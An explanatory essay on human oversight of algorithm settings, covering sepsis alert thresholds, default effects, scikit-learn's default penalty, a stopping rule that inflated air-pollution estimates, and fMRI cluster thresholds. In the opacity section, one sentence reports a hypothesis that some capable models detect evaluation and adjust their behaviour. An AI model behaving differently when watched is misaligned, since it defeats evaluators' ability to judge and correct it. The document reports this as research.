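# Human oversight of parameter choices in opaque algorithmic systems

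## What a parameter is and who sets it

A parameter is a quantity that controls how an algorithm behaves and that a person or another program sets from outside the algorithm. Its value in a particular run is its setting. For example, hospital software that watches patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises an alert when a risk score reaches a number that someone chose. Someone also chose the similarity score at which a police face search returns a match.

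Many such systems are opaque, meaning that their users cannot inspect how they get from input to output. Human oversight of a system means that identified people are able and obliged to understand, question, change or stop it, and it covers the system's settings as well as its individual results. Settings are easy to forget because most programs produce plausible output across a wide range of values, and a badly chosen value rarely causes a crash that would prompt people to investigate.

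### Parameters and learned weights

Practitioners also use "parameters" for the numbers that machine-learning programs extract from past data and use to make predictions. "Learned weights" is a clearer name for these, because training produces them and nobody sets them directly. When Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe a hospital updating "model parameters" from its own historical records, they mean learned weights. The alert threshold on the same software is a parameter in the sense that matters for oversight, since a person can change it directly.

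A threshold is the lowest score at which a system reports a match, raises an alert or triggers a decision. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic Systems builds into its electronic medical records, gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the current version with the threshold at 25 in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

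A stopping rule sets when a procedure ends. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) describes one such rule, early stopping. A developer trains a model on 80 percent of the data and sets aside the other 20 percent. The error on the 80 percent shrinks with each round of training. The error on the 20 percent also shrinks at first, but grows once the model starts to fit accidents of the training data. The developer then stops training and returns to the model from a few rounds earlier.

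Hyperparameters are settings for the training process. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalized logistic regression, so its training included a penalty on large weights, and a number chosen beforehand set the strength of that penalty. Without a penalty, the weights fit quirks in the training records, while a very strong penalty shrinks them until the model barely distinguishes one patient from another.

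A language model's configuration consists of the model version, the prompt with its standing instructions, and numerical settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is. Two people can type the same question under different configurations and get different answers.

These kinds overlap (early stopping is arguably a hyperparameter as well), but the exact boundaries matter little. A parameter of any kind can have a default, the setting that applies when the user specifies none.

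### Two thresholds, one list

In an invented example of what a threshold does, a closed system scores 1,000 cases for fraud from 0 to 100, and 50 of them are actually fraudulent. A false positive is a legitimate case that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent case that it misses.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Cases flagged | True cases flagged | False positives | False negatives |
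|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 removes 65 false alarms but misses 15 more real frauds. The scoring is identical at both thresholds. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which nobody can determine from the model.

Real systems show the same trade-off, usually in smaller steps. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* studied an emergency-department model that alerted at an estimated probability of 0.05. That setting caught 76.4 percent of cases, with a median of 9.64 false alerts a day. A setting of 0.04 would have caught 79.0 percent, with 11.16 false alerts a day.

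An investigator in the invented example who receives only a list of 40 names cannot tell which threshold was in force. The list could come from a threshold of 80 in an ordinary month, or a threshold of 60 in a quiet month when few cases scored high. If the threshold was 80 and she follows up every name, she will find 25 frauds, a hit rate of 62.5 percent, which looks respectable. But her list does not include the 25 frauds that the system missed. With a threshold of 60 in the same month, her hit rate would have been one in three, and she might well have thought the system worse, even though it would have caught 40 of the 50 frauds.

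A random sample of 100 unflagged cases would contain, on average, between two and three frauds at the higher threshold and about one at the lower. That difference is too small for her to tell reliably which threshold was used, so she has to find whoever chose it.

### From the vendor to the bedside

Several people usually chose a parameter's value, or could have. Epic's sepsis threshold is a good example because researchers have documented most of the stages in setting it.

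The developers come first, and they can see the code, the training data and the hyperparameters. According to Tuttle and colleagues, the second version of the model has 66 features derived from 900 candidate variables, combined in an ensemble of decision trees. Developers of such models often use an automatic tuner, a program that trains a model under many hyperparameter settings and keeps whichever scores best on data held aside. The tuner optimizes only the measure of success that its programmer gave it, and it has no information about hospital wards beyond what that measure captures.

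Next comes the vendor, which supplies the system and in this case is Epic again. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a hospital's initial evaluation. It also recommended disregarding scores from a patient's first hour when no complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this second recommendation in their study of 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, and had to exclude 9.8 to 30.1 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

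The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, makes the final choice of threshold. It may not be able to see inside the model, but it has its own patients' scores and outcomes, which the vendor lacks. Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, ran the model in the autumn of 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Using one score per stay and a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that the model flagged 62 percent of the hospital stays in which sepsis developed, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician would experience, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

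A threshold of 25 also means different things at different hospitals. The score ranks patients by risk and is not a probability. Wong and colleagues found that their four health systems would need thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37 to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. If all four had adopted 25, one would have caught fewer than 60 percent, and the other three would have caught more but with more false alerts. Some of this variation may arise because each site had refitted the model's learned weights to its own patients before turning it on. Whatever the cause, a hospital has to check its threshold locally, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. In a hospital that skips the check, the vendor's recommendation can easily become the default.

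The last person involved is the operator, the nurse or doctor who runs the system case by case. The operator has to respond when an alert appears, but can do this without knowing what score triggered it, or that a colleague in another city would not have received an alert for the same patient.

Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that responsibility for computer systems is hard to locate because "many hands" design and operate them. De Laat lists opacity as another such obstacle, and both apply to the sepsis threshold.

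### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 account is the standard explanation of why people cannot see into these systems. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates it, opacity can come from deliberate corporate or state secrecy, from technical illiteracy (reading code is a specialist skill), or from scale, when the mathematics involves too many dimensions at once for human reasoning to follow.

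COMPAS is opaque almost entirely because it is protected as a trade secret. It is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some American courts consult it at sentencing. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that the statistical model is simple enough for any reviewer with statistical training to assess, given access.

Companies that build large general-purpose models seem to be growing more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 index also used rewritten indicators and added new companies, which may explain some of the fall. It doesn't explain all of it, because AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in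 2025.

De Laat describes scale as a different obstacle, one that can make a system hard to understand even when each part is readable. Anyone can trace a single decision tree from top to bottom. But to gain accuracy, developers train hundreds of trees on slightly different samples of the data and take the majority vote, so no single tree explains the result, and publishing all of them would not help much.

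How opaque a system is also depends on who is trying to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses this side of Burrell's account, in which a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to the person who has to use it. For example, a hospital statistician may understand a system that is opaque to a night nurse.

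Sources disagree about which of the three sources of opacity can be remedied. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* holds that regulation can ease secrecy and education can ease illiteracy, while scale is inherent to machine learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* treats secrecy as the hardest to remove, and sometimes undesirable to remove, and proposes to handle both illiteracy and scale by building systems that generate explanations. Rost favours disclosure for tools like COMPAS but thinks it fails for the most capable models, because some of them detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. If he is right, running a test and looking at the output is a less reliable way to judge a setting in those models. He offers the pattern as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone.

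Most of this difficulty does not apply to thresholds. A threshold is one number and one comparison, even when the model that computes the score has a billion learned weights. If a user does not know the threshold, someone has withheld it, nobody thought to pass it on, or the user never asked. Hyperparameters are harder to understand because they act through training. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows Anders Søgaard's term "training opacity" for the case where even experts cannot work out how the data gave rise to the learned weights. In that case, an expert can read the penalty in a configuration file but may have to retrain the model to find out what a different penalty would have done.

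### Choosing, reviewing, overriding

People use "human oversight" for at least three different acts. A health system that compares thresholds against its own records and adopts one is choosing a setting. An outside team that tests whether a threshold of 25 suits the health system's patients, as Tuttle and colleagues did, is reviewing a setting that someone else proposed. A doctor who dismisses an alert after looking at the patient is overriding a single output, and the threshold stays the same for the next patient.

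Overriding is the most visible of these and also the weakest, as the invented example shows. Suppose the investigator never makes a mistake. She throws out 80 false positives at a threshold of 60, and 15 at a threshold of 80. Her final list contains only frauds in both cases, but it lacks 10 frauds at the lower threshold and 25 at the higher one, because she can only reject cases the system flags. She may catch some of the missing cases by other means, but without the system's help.

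Institutions sometimes allow one of these acts and assume they have secured the others. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. According to Rost, the court could not verify the proprietary method, so it told judges to be careful. A judge in Wisconsin can therefore override a COMPAS score but cannot review how the tool calculates it, because the method is still a trade secret.

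Muting an alert both overrides an output and applies a parameter. Many hospitals let clinicians silence an alert they judge to be false, and the software then suppresses further alerts for a fixed time, which someone other than the clinician has typically chosen. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after every alert and found that the model became worse at ranking patients about to develop sepsis above the rest. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In their explanation, patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alarms early, so the silence covers the hours when a real warning would have come. The result comes from a preprint on one hospital group, and the simulation also muted alerts that staff would have acted on, so the harm in practice may be smaller. Wong and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence, found that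 it cut the number of alerts substantially, and recommend silencing. Most of the remaining alerts were still false, and they caution that silencing cannot make alerts more accurate. They don't report how silencing changed the model's ranking of patients, which a hospital needs to know, along with the number of alerts saved, to choose a duration.

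## Why people keep the default

If a hospital runs the Epic sepsis model at a threshold of 25 because Epic suggested it, the hospital may never have decided that 25 was right. Software users accept most of their settings this way. Psychologists can explain fairly well why people keep defaults, but their explanation comes from studying simpler choices than these.

### Three causes of default effects

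The best-known example is organ donation. Some countries register people as donors only if they ask, and few people sign up. Others register everyone who does not object, and their registration rates are in the high nineties percent.

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep the default. Keeping it takes no effort. People also treat it as a recommendation because they assume whoever chose it knew what they were doing. Finally, people judge other options against the default, and they tend to give more weight to what they would lose by changing it than to what they would gain.

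*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out choices. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied a lot, with 46 datasets showing a clearly positive effect, ten showing no significant effect and two showing lower uptake.

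Two trained raters scored every study on how strongly its design would trigger each cause, to see which mattered most. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, though the status quo result became marginal under a different statistical method. Effort made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into this because hardly any studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Real institutions do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

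In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) found in four experiments that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and that the advantage was trivial or disappeared when they had more time.

The participants in these studies knew that they were making a choice. An analyst who runs a program with 40 parameters, however, may never see 39 of them, and extra time does not help with a decision she doesn't know about. The 27-point figure is therefore a poor guide to software, where users could well be more likely to keep the default.

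### How few settings anyone changes

Designers have long assumed that users leave settings alone. O'Reilly's *If You Can't Avoid Preferences* quotes the usability expert Jakob Nielsen to that effect. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), Xu, Jin and colleagues counted how many users had changed each parameter from its default in three systems. They obtained the settings of every customer running one version of a commercial storage system, which they call Storage-A, and collected configuration files that users of the Apache web server and the MySQL database had posted online.

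| System | Parameters studied | Installations | Changed by no user | Changed by fewer than 1% of users | Changed by more than half of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage-A | 412 | many thousands | 23.3% | 54.1% | 6.1% |
| Apache | 90 | 168 | 23.3% | 31.1% | 16.7% |
| MySQL | 221 | 260 | 33.0% | 49.8% | 10.0% |

The Storage-A row is the most trustworthy because the Apache and MySQL files came largely from people asking for help, who may have changed more settings than most, or changed them badly. These are also professional administrators, with more technical skill than ordinary users.

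The number of parameters keeps growing. Hadoop MapReduce, a system for processing large datasets, had 17 parameters in its first release in 2006 and 173 in its October 2013 release. MySQL had 461 when Xu and colleagues counted, and according to *The Same Only Different* (2025) it now has more than 600. One reason is that adding a parameter lets developers avoid a decision. Xu and colleagues reproduce a discussion in which Hadoop's developers, unsure what value to choose, ask "how about making it configurable?" The researchers found no evidence that anyone had ever used the resulting parameter.

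Good defaults only partly explain why people leave these settings alone. Many defaults must be good enough, since nobody needs to adjust the size of an internal memory block on a database that runs well. But when Xu and colleagues examined configuration errors that users had reported, they found that keeping the default had caused 94 of 207 Storage-A errors (45 percent), 24 of 45 for MySQL, 12 of 40 for Hadoop and 7 of 40 for Apache. In one Hadoop case, the default location for stored data was a temporary directory, and the users who kept it lost their data when the machines restarted.

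Almost all of these errors involved parameters that a fair number of other users had changed, because the right value depended on the machine or the workload. Almost none involved the obscure parameters that nobody touches. The figures do not measure the risk of keeping a default, since people who kept one and had no trouble did not file a report. They also leave out everyone whose default was wrong but did no visible damage. For example, a user whose estimate is 20 percent too low probably won't call support, as a user who loses data would.

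### The case for defaults

Defaults are still useful. Without them, a biologist comparing two groups of samples would have to learn the internals of every program she uses before getting a first result, and she would probably choose worse settings than the developers did.

In *Ten Simple Rules for Developing Usable Software in Computational Biology*, List, Ebert and Albrecht (2017) advise developers to expose only a small set of parameters whose effects any user can easily understand, and to put the rest in an expert section with thorough documentation. They argue that a full list confuses people and invites nonsensical settings. Xu and colleagues' figures support this advice. For nearly half of Storage-A's numeric parameters, the customers who changed the value used at most five different settings in total, so a short menu would have served them as well as a free choice of number. Xu and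 colleagues estimate that the vendor could hide or remove 52 percent of the parameters and affect fewer than 1 percent of customers.

Defaults also make results comparable. If two laboratories run the same program with the same settings, any difference in their results must come from something else, such as the samples. If each laboratory chooses its own settings, nobody can tell whether the settings caused the difference. List and colleagues point out that researchers who compare competing tools tend to run each one on its defaults, which gives developers another reason to choose them carefully. They recommend conservative defaults that work in a wide range of situations, with a justification where possible, and a log of the settings used for each result.

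Some vendors now claim that their defaults are scientifically valid as well as convenient. Majorbio Cloud is a Chinese platform for analysing microbiome data, the genetic material of whole communities of microbes. A user picks a type of analysis and clicks once. Preset parameters then determine how the platform subsamples the sequences, measures the distance between samples, calculates correlations and forms clusters. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Majorbio Cloud 2026 provides comprehensive analysis workflows for microbiome* that the presets rest on authoritative literature and expert consensus, and therefore "ensure scientific validity and reproducibility". They all work for the company behind the platform, and report that more than 150,000 researchers have used the wider platform since 2016.

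That claim is reasonable about reproducibility, since the same presets applied to the same data should give the same answer if the software version has not changed. But whether the answer is valid depends on the data and the question. Subsampling, for example, discards sequences until every sample has the same number, which makes samples easier to compare but can lose rare organisms. That may be harmless in a study of the most common gut bacteria but ruinous in a search for a rare pathogen, and experts who agree on a preset cannot know which study the user is doing. The claim also makes the preset look even more like a recommendation, and of the proposed causes of default effects, that one has the best support in the meta-analysis.

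### What scikit-learn does to a logistic regression

Scikit-learn is a free Python library and one of the standard tools of machine learning. It includes logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from one or more predictors. Textbook logistic regression doesn't penalize large coefficients, but scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* does unless the user turns the penalty off. This has been the default for years, and it appears in the documentation for *sklearn.linear_model.sparse.LogisticRegression* in the early version 0.10.

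With the default, training looks for the coefficients $w_j$ and the intercept $b$ that minimize

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]+\frac{1}{2C}\sum_j w_j^2$$

where

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_{ij})}}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred in case $i$ and 0 if it didn't, $x_{ij}$ is the value of predictor $j$ in that case, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. The first sum is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The second is the penalty, which grows with the square of each coefficient. The hyperparameter $C$ has a default of 1.0. A smaller value strengthens the penalty, and an infinite value removes it.

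A dataset of eight cases with a single predictor shows the effect of the default penalty. A user posted it in scikit-learn's *Suggestion*, a public thread asking the developers to support models without a penalty. The outcome occurred in one of the four cases where the predictor was 0 and in three of the four where it was 1. Without a penalty, the model reproduces those frequencies, 25 and 75 percent, and its coefficient of 2.20 means the odds of the outcome are nine times higher in the second group. With the default penalty, the coefficient falls to 0.67, the predicted probabilities become 42 and 58 percent, and the odds ratio drops to just under two.

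The first sum in the formula grows with every extra case, while the penalty does not. So the same default has less effect on a larger dataset, even when the proportions are identical:

| Cases | Coefficient, no penalty | Coefficient, default penalty | Odds ratio, default penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| 800 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 8.5 |

Jesse Livezey raised this dependence on sample size for a related penalty in a 2019 scikit-learn mailing list thread, *Difference in normalization between Lasso and LogisticRegression + L1*.

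A predictor's units also affect the result. Suppose the user records the predictor in the eight cases as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. A coefficient one-tenth the size now has the same effect on the prediction, and its penalty is one-hundredth of what it was. The odds ratio between the groups becomes 8.5, the same as if she had collected 800 cases, although only the scale has changed. For this reason, scikit-learn's user guide, *Linear Models*, advises standardizing predictors (putting them on a common scale) before fitting penalized models of this family.

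A user could easily miss the effect of the default penalty. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the penalized and unpenalized models classify the eight cases identically and get six right, so checking accuracy would not show the difference between them. With a cut-off of 70 percent, the unpenalized model flags four cases and the penalized model flags none.

Eric Van der Velden found scikit-learn's default penalty by writing his own logistic regression, whose coefficients matched the library's exactly after he added the missing term. He asked on the mailing list why the penalty was always there. Mueller (2019), one of the library's developers, replied in *LogisticRegression* that users could now switch it off and that he had asked for clearer documentation. The documentation now states that the penalty applies by default.

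### The dispute over the penalty

In August 2019 a blogger signing as W. D. published a post called "Scikit-learn's Defaults are Wrong". Giovanni Lanzani, whose company sells data science courses, agreed. He called the default penalty setting of 1.0 a magic number that hides the need to tune the penalty to the data, and complained that beginners copy tutorials that never mention it.

Rieck (2020), in *The Power of Defaults*, was more worried about published research. Scientists usually report only the settings they selected, so a penalty applied by default goes unreported and readers will assume an ordinary logistic regression. He likes defaults in general, but to fix this one he proposed removing the penalty from the existing method and offering a second method with "regularised" in its name.

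Part of the disagreement is about what the library is for. In the *Suggestion* thread, a developer replied that interpreting coefficients is statistical analysis, "which is not really the focus of scikit-learn". Someone who only wants good predictions has little reason to care that a penalty shrinks the coefficients, and the penalty often improves predictions on new cases. Users who had come from R, a language popular with statisticians, wanted the coefficients themselves and were startled to find that a penalty had shrunk them.

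In *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) defended a default penalty for both estimation and prediction, though he agreed with W. D. that users should scale their predictors and that defaults should be as clear as possible. The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each coefficient is probably within about two units of zero, which he considers reasonable for suitably scaled predictors. Without any penalty, estimates from small samples are noisy, and when a predictor perfectly separates the two outcomes, its coefficient grows without limit. In the eight cases, the unpenalized estimate of 2.20 has a standard error of about 1.6, so it is very uncertain.

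Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist, disagreed with Gelman in the same post. Epidemiologists often put age and sex into a model to remove their influence from the effect they are studying. A penalty shrinks those coefficients too, so some of the distortion remains. Under Gelman's preferred scaling, the amount also depends on how wide an age range the study recruited. Greenland would accept a weak penalty, worth about two observations of information, and notes that even this solves the problem of perfect separation. His larger objection is that most people who use a default will not notice the distortion and will defend their results by saying that they followed accepted practice, as they already do with the 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance.

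Gelman conceded that this happens and replied that it is a reason to have better defaults. For estimating a causal effect, Greenland seems to have the stronger argument, since a library's developers cannot know which predictors a user has included to adjust for. But he also proposes a default, though a weaker one, and neither man wants to leave users without one.

One commenter on the post wanted the program to stop at each modelling choice until the user supplied a value. He was happy for developers to set defaults that govern only "how well did we calculate a thing", since they know more about computation than their users do. Rieck draws a similar line, allowing defaults that affect speed but not results. This rule is sensible, but developers can misjudge which parameters it covers. For example, the default that distorted a well-known set of air pollution estimates was a stopping rule,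 which looks like pure computation.

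## How an unexamined setting hides an error

The air pollution estimates came from the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study, in which researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared daily deaths with daily pollution in the 90 largest American cities from 1987 to 1994. They measured pollution as PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across. In 2002 they found that their software had stopped before finishing the calculation, which made their main estimate about 50% higher than the same model would otherwise have given.

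### Why the program stopped too soon

PM10 has a small effect on daily deaths, while season and weather have large ones. If an influenza epidemic comes at a time of year when pollution is also high, a simple comparison will attribute some of the influenza deaths to pollution. To avoid this, the researchers used a generalized additive model, a kind of regression that fits one flexible curve to the calendar and another to the temperature. The estimated effect of pollution is then based only on deaths that the curves leave unexplained.

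A computer can solve an ordinary linear regression exactly. For a model with two or more flexible curves, the *gam* function in S-Plus, a commercial statistics package, had to approach the solution by repetition. It fitted each term in turn to whatever the other terms left unexplained, then cycled through them again. By default, version 3.4 stopped cycling once a round changed the fit by less than 0.001, or after 10 rounds, and an outer loop around this one had the same two limits (Dominici, McDermott and colleagues, 2002, *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*).

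A small last step can mean that the program is close to the solution, or just that it is moving slowly. Suppose each round leaves a fraction $r$ of the remaining error. If the error before the last round was $e$, that round reduced it to $re$, so the last step was $d = e - re = (1-r)e$. The error still left is therefore

$$re = d\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

When $r$ is 0.5, a last step of 0.001 leaves an error of 0.001, which is what a user would probably expect from a tolerance of 0.001. When $r$ is 0.99, the same step leaves an error of 0.099. Stopping after 10 rounds is no safer if progress is slow:

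| Fraction of error each round leaves | Error left after a last step of 0.001 | Share of the starting error left after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 90% |

Progress is slow when the terms overlap. In the simplest case, a regression that fits two predictors in turn, $r$ is the square of the correlation between them, so it reaches 0.99 when the correlation is 0.995. Temperature follows the seasons, so the calendar and temperature curves can account for the same deaths. The formula only illustrates the problem, because *gam* monitored the overall fit and not the pollution coefficient. Monitoring the fit was probably worse, since near the best fit a coefficient can move noticeably while the fit hardly changes.

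The order of the calculation probably explains why the errors were overestimates. The algorithm, as Dominici and colleagues describe it, starts every term at zero and fits the pollution term first. This first fit attributes seasonal deaths to pollution too, and later rounds gradually reassign them to the curves. If the program stops early, some of those deaths remain attributed to pollution.

### How large the error was

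Nobody knows the true effect of PM10 on deaths in any city, so Dominici and colleagues measured the bias on artificial data. They fitted a simplified version of their model to deaths among people over 75 in Pittsburgh, which gave a 0.51 percent rise in deaths for every extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre of air. They treated that figure as the truth, generated 1,000 series of daily deaths, and analysed each in three ways: with *gam* at its defaults, with *gam* at a tolerance of $10^{-15}$ and up to 1,000 rounds, and with a Poisson regression using a simpler kind of curve that needs no cycling between terms. They repeated this with less seasonal control and with a second type of smoothing called LOESS.

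| Smoothing method | Seasonal control | True effect | Bias, *gam* default | Bias, *gam* strict | Bias, Poisson regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splines | More | 0.51% | 36% | 7% | 2% |
| Splines | Less | 0.73% | 22% | 17% | 0% |
| LOESS | More | 0.53% | 42% | 18% | 9% |
| LOESS | Less | 0.73% | 24% | 18% | 1% |

The default settings performed worst in the models with the most seasonal control, which a cautious researcher would choose. This was partly because the true effect was smaller in those models. In a further simulation, the percentage bias grew as the true effect shrank and as pollution tracked season and temperature more closely. Strict settings reduced the bias but still left 7 to 18 percent. Dominici and colleagues point out that *gam* is designed to allow some bias in exchange for less variable estimates.

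They then reanalysed the real data from the 90 cities. The published estimate was a 0.41 percent rise in deaths for every extra 10 micrograms of PM10. With strict settings the estimate fell to 0.27 percent, and with the Poisson regression to 0.21 percent. The published estimate had a standard error of 0.05, so the usual range of two standard errors on each side, 0.31 to 0.51, excluded both new figures.

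It is hard to say which of the new figures is right. When the researchers reduced the seasonal control in the Poisson regression, its estimate rose from 0.21 to 0.31 percent, nearly as large a change as tightening the stopping rule had produced. In their editorial *New Problems for an Old Design*, the same researchers (Samet, Dominici and colleagues, 2002) warn against treating any one model as correct. But while epidemiologists can argue about how much seasonal control is appropriate, nobody would defend stopping a calculation before it has finished.

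In every version of the analysis, deaths rose with pollution, and Samet and colleagues put the probability of a positive effect at essentially 1 both before and after the correction. Separate studies that followed people for years found larger effects from long-term exposure, and those studies did not depend on these daily comparisons.

Strict settings did not correct the standard errors. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004) explain in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* that, to save computation, *gam* calculated the uncertainty of the pollution estimate as if the flexible curves were straight lines. This made the estimate look more precise than it was. Samet and colleagues argue that the pooled result for 90 cities was not affected. Their method splits the total variation into a part within cities and a part between them, so understating the first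 part overstates the second by the same amount, an offset that does not occur in a study of a single city.

### How the error came to light

Samet and colleagues say they found the problem during "an in-depth exploration of model sensitivity". Revkin (2002), in the New York Times report *Data Revised on Soot in Air and Deaths*, adds that the team tried a new method on its old figures as part of a continuing check for flaws. The results differed, and the team traced the difference to the default settings.

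The team had statistical expertise, and one of its members, Scott Zeger, chaired the biostatistics department at Johns Hopkins. Dominici and colleagues say that using the defaults was standard practice in environmental epidemiology until they looked into it. In *Computers don't make mistakes, people do*, a message to users of a rival statistics package, Pagano (2002) said the mistake took five years to discover and blamed researchers who accepted a default "without investigating its effects". Some press reports misleadingly called it a software glitch, but the program stopped exactly where it was set to stop.

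The discovery came while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was reviewing its national limits on particles. Daily studies like this one were central to the Criteria Document, the scientific summary on which the EPA bases its limits. *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards* (Esworthy, 2005), a briefing for Congress, reports that the agency's outside advisers had indicated they would probably approve the document once the EPA made the changes they had requested. They did not approve it at their July 2002 meeting. The EPA asked the researchers behind about 40 studies to reanalyse their data, and panels appointed by the Health Effects Institute, which had funded the Johns Hopkins work, reviewed the results. Most of the estimates fell, by widely varying amounts, but the link between particles and deaths or illness remained.

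The EPA issued the final document in October 2004, and the software problem caused only part of the delay. According to the EPA's *Air Quality Criteria for Particulate Matter* (2004), the advisers also held back the chapters on toxicology, human health and the overall synthesis at a meeting in August 2003, and the EPA had to revise them extensively. The error did not overturn the policy. An agency spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times article *Air Pollution Deaths Overstated, Study Finds* (2002) that it "doesn't derail" the particle standard.

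The maker of S-Plus tightened the defaults in version 6.1 to a tolerance of $10^{-7}$ and 30 rounds. Samet and colleagues note that even much stricter settings took little extra time on 2002 computers.

### Cluster thresholds in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Researchers divide the brain image into small cubes called voxels and test each one for activity. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* puts the number of tests in a typical scan at roughly 50,000. If each test had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 2,500 voxels would appear active even if none of them were.

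To avoid this, many researchers look for clusters of neighbouring voxels, using two thresholds. The first, the cluster-defining threshold, determines which voxels count as active. The second is a minimum cluster size, which the software calculates with a formula so that no more than 5 percent of studies should report a false cluster anywhere in the brain. But the user has to supply the first threshold. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) called this choice "arbitrary, even though it is crucial for the resulting inference". A low threshold can merge separate regions, and a high one can miss active regions.

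In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested whether the 5 percent figure was true. They took public brain scans of healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task or belonged to two different groups, so any cluster they found was false. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) reports that the formula performed well overall with a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.001, but gave false results far more than 5 percent of the time with the looser threshold of p = 0.01.

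The formula assumes that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve, and that the image is equally smooth everywhere. In real scans the similarity extends farther than the curve implies and the smoothness varies, so chance produces large clusters more often than the formula predicts. The software still prints a corrected p-value, and the user can't tell from the printout that the assumptions have failed.

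Some researchers skipped the formula and picked the minimum size themselves, and a common rule combined p = 0.001 with a minimum of 10 voxels. When *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015) tested that rule on scans with no real effect, the chance of at least one false cluster was between 50 and 90 percent for all but one of the software functions. The volume of 10 voxels also varies between programs. It is 80 cubic millimetres when voxels are 2 millimetres wide, but 270 in the AFNI package, which resamples images to 3 millimetres by default.

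The 2016 paper drew many replies. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston answered that the formula fails only with a low cluster-defining threshold and that this was already well known. They seem to be right about the theory, but the warning had not reached everyone who needed it. Eklund and colleagues estimate that at least 10 percent of 23,000 published fMRI studies, or 2,300, used the p = 0.01 threshold. They published a correction to their original paper, which had implied that a larger, unspecified share of the literature was affected.

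Other critics said the pretend tasks were unrealistic because there was only one task and everyone had the same timing. So Eklund and colleagues repeated the analysis with two pretend tasks and longer rests, and in one version gave each person random timing. The false positive rates did not fall, and random timing, if anything, raised them slightly. At the Beijing site, one of three, the formula also performed poorly at the strict threshold of p = 0.001 when they tested a single group. That threshold is therefore safer but doesn't guarantee a 5 percent error rate.

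In their 2016 paper, Eklund and colleagues had themselves used the software's default, which resamples the scans to a resolution of 2 millimetres before the analysis, and had not discussed it. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the results depend heavily on this resolution.

A permutation test avoids the formula's assumptions by shuffling the group labels many times and recording how large the clusters get by chance in the actual data. In the 2016 study, it gave the correct error rate whenever researchers compared two groups, though it sometimes failed for a single group. Eklund and colleagues later fixed this by using a two-sided test and removing noise from the scans, but for the Oulu site they first had to retrain the noise-removal program. The three most common fMRI packages now all support permutation tests.

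Besides the problem with the threshold, many studies reported no formal correction for multiple tests. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 in which 41 percent reported none.

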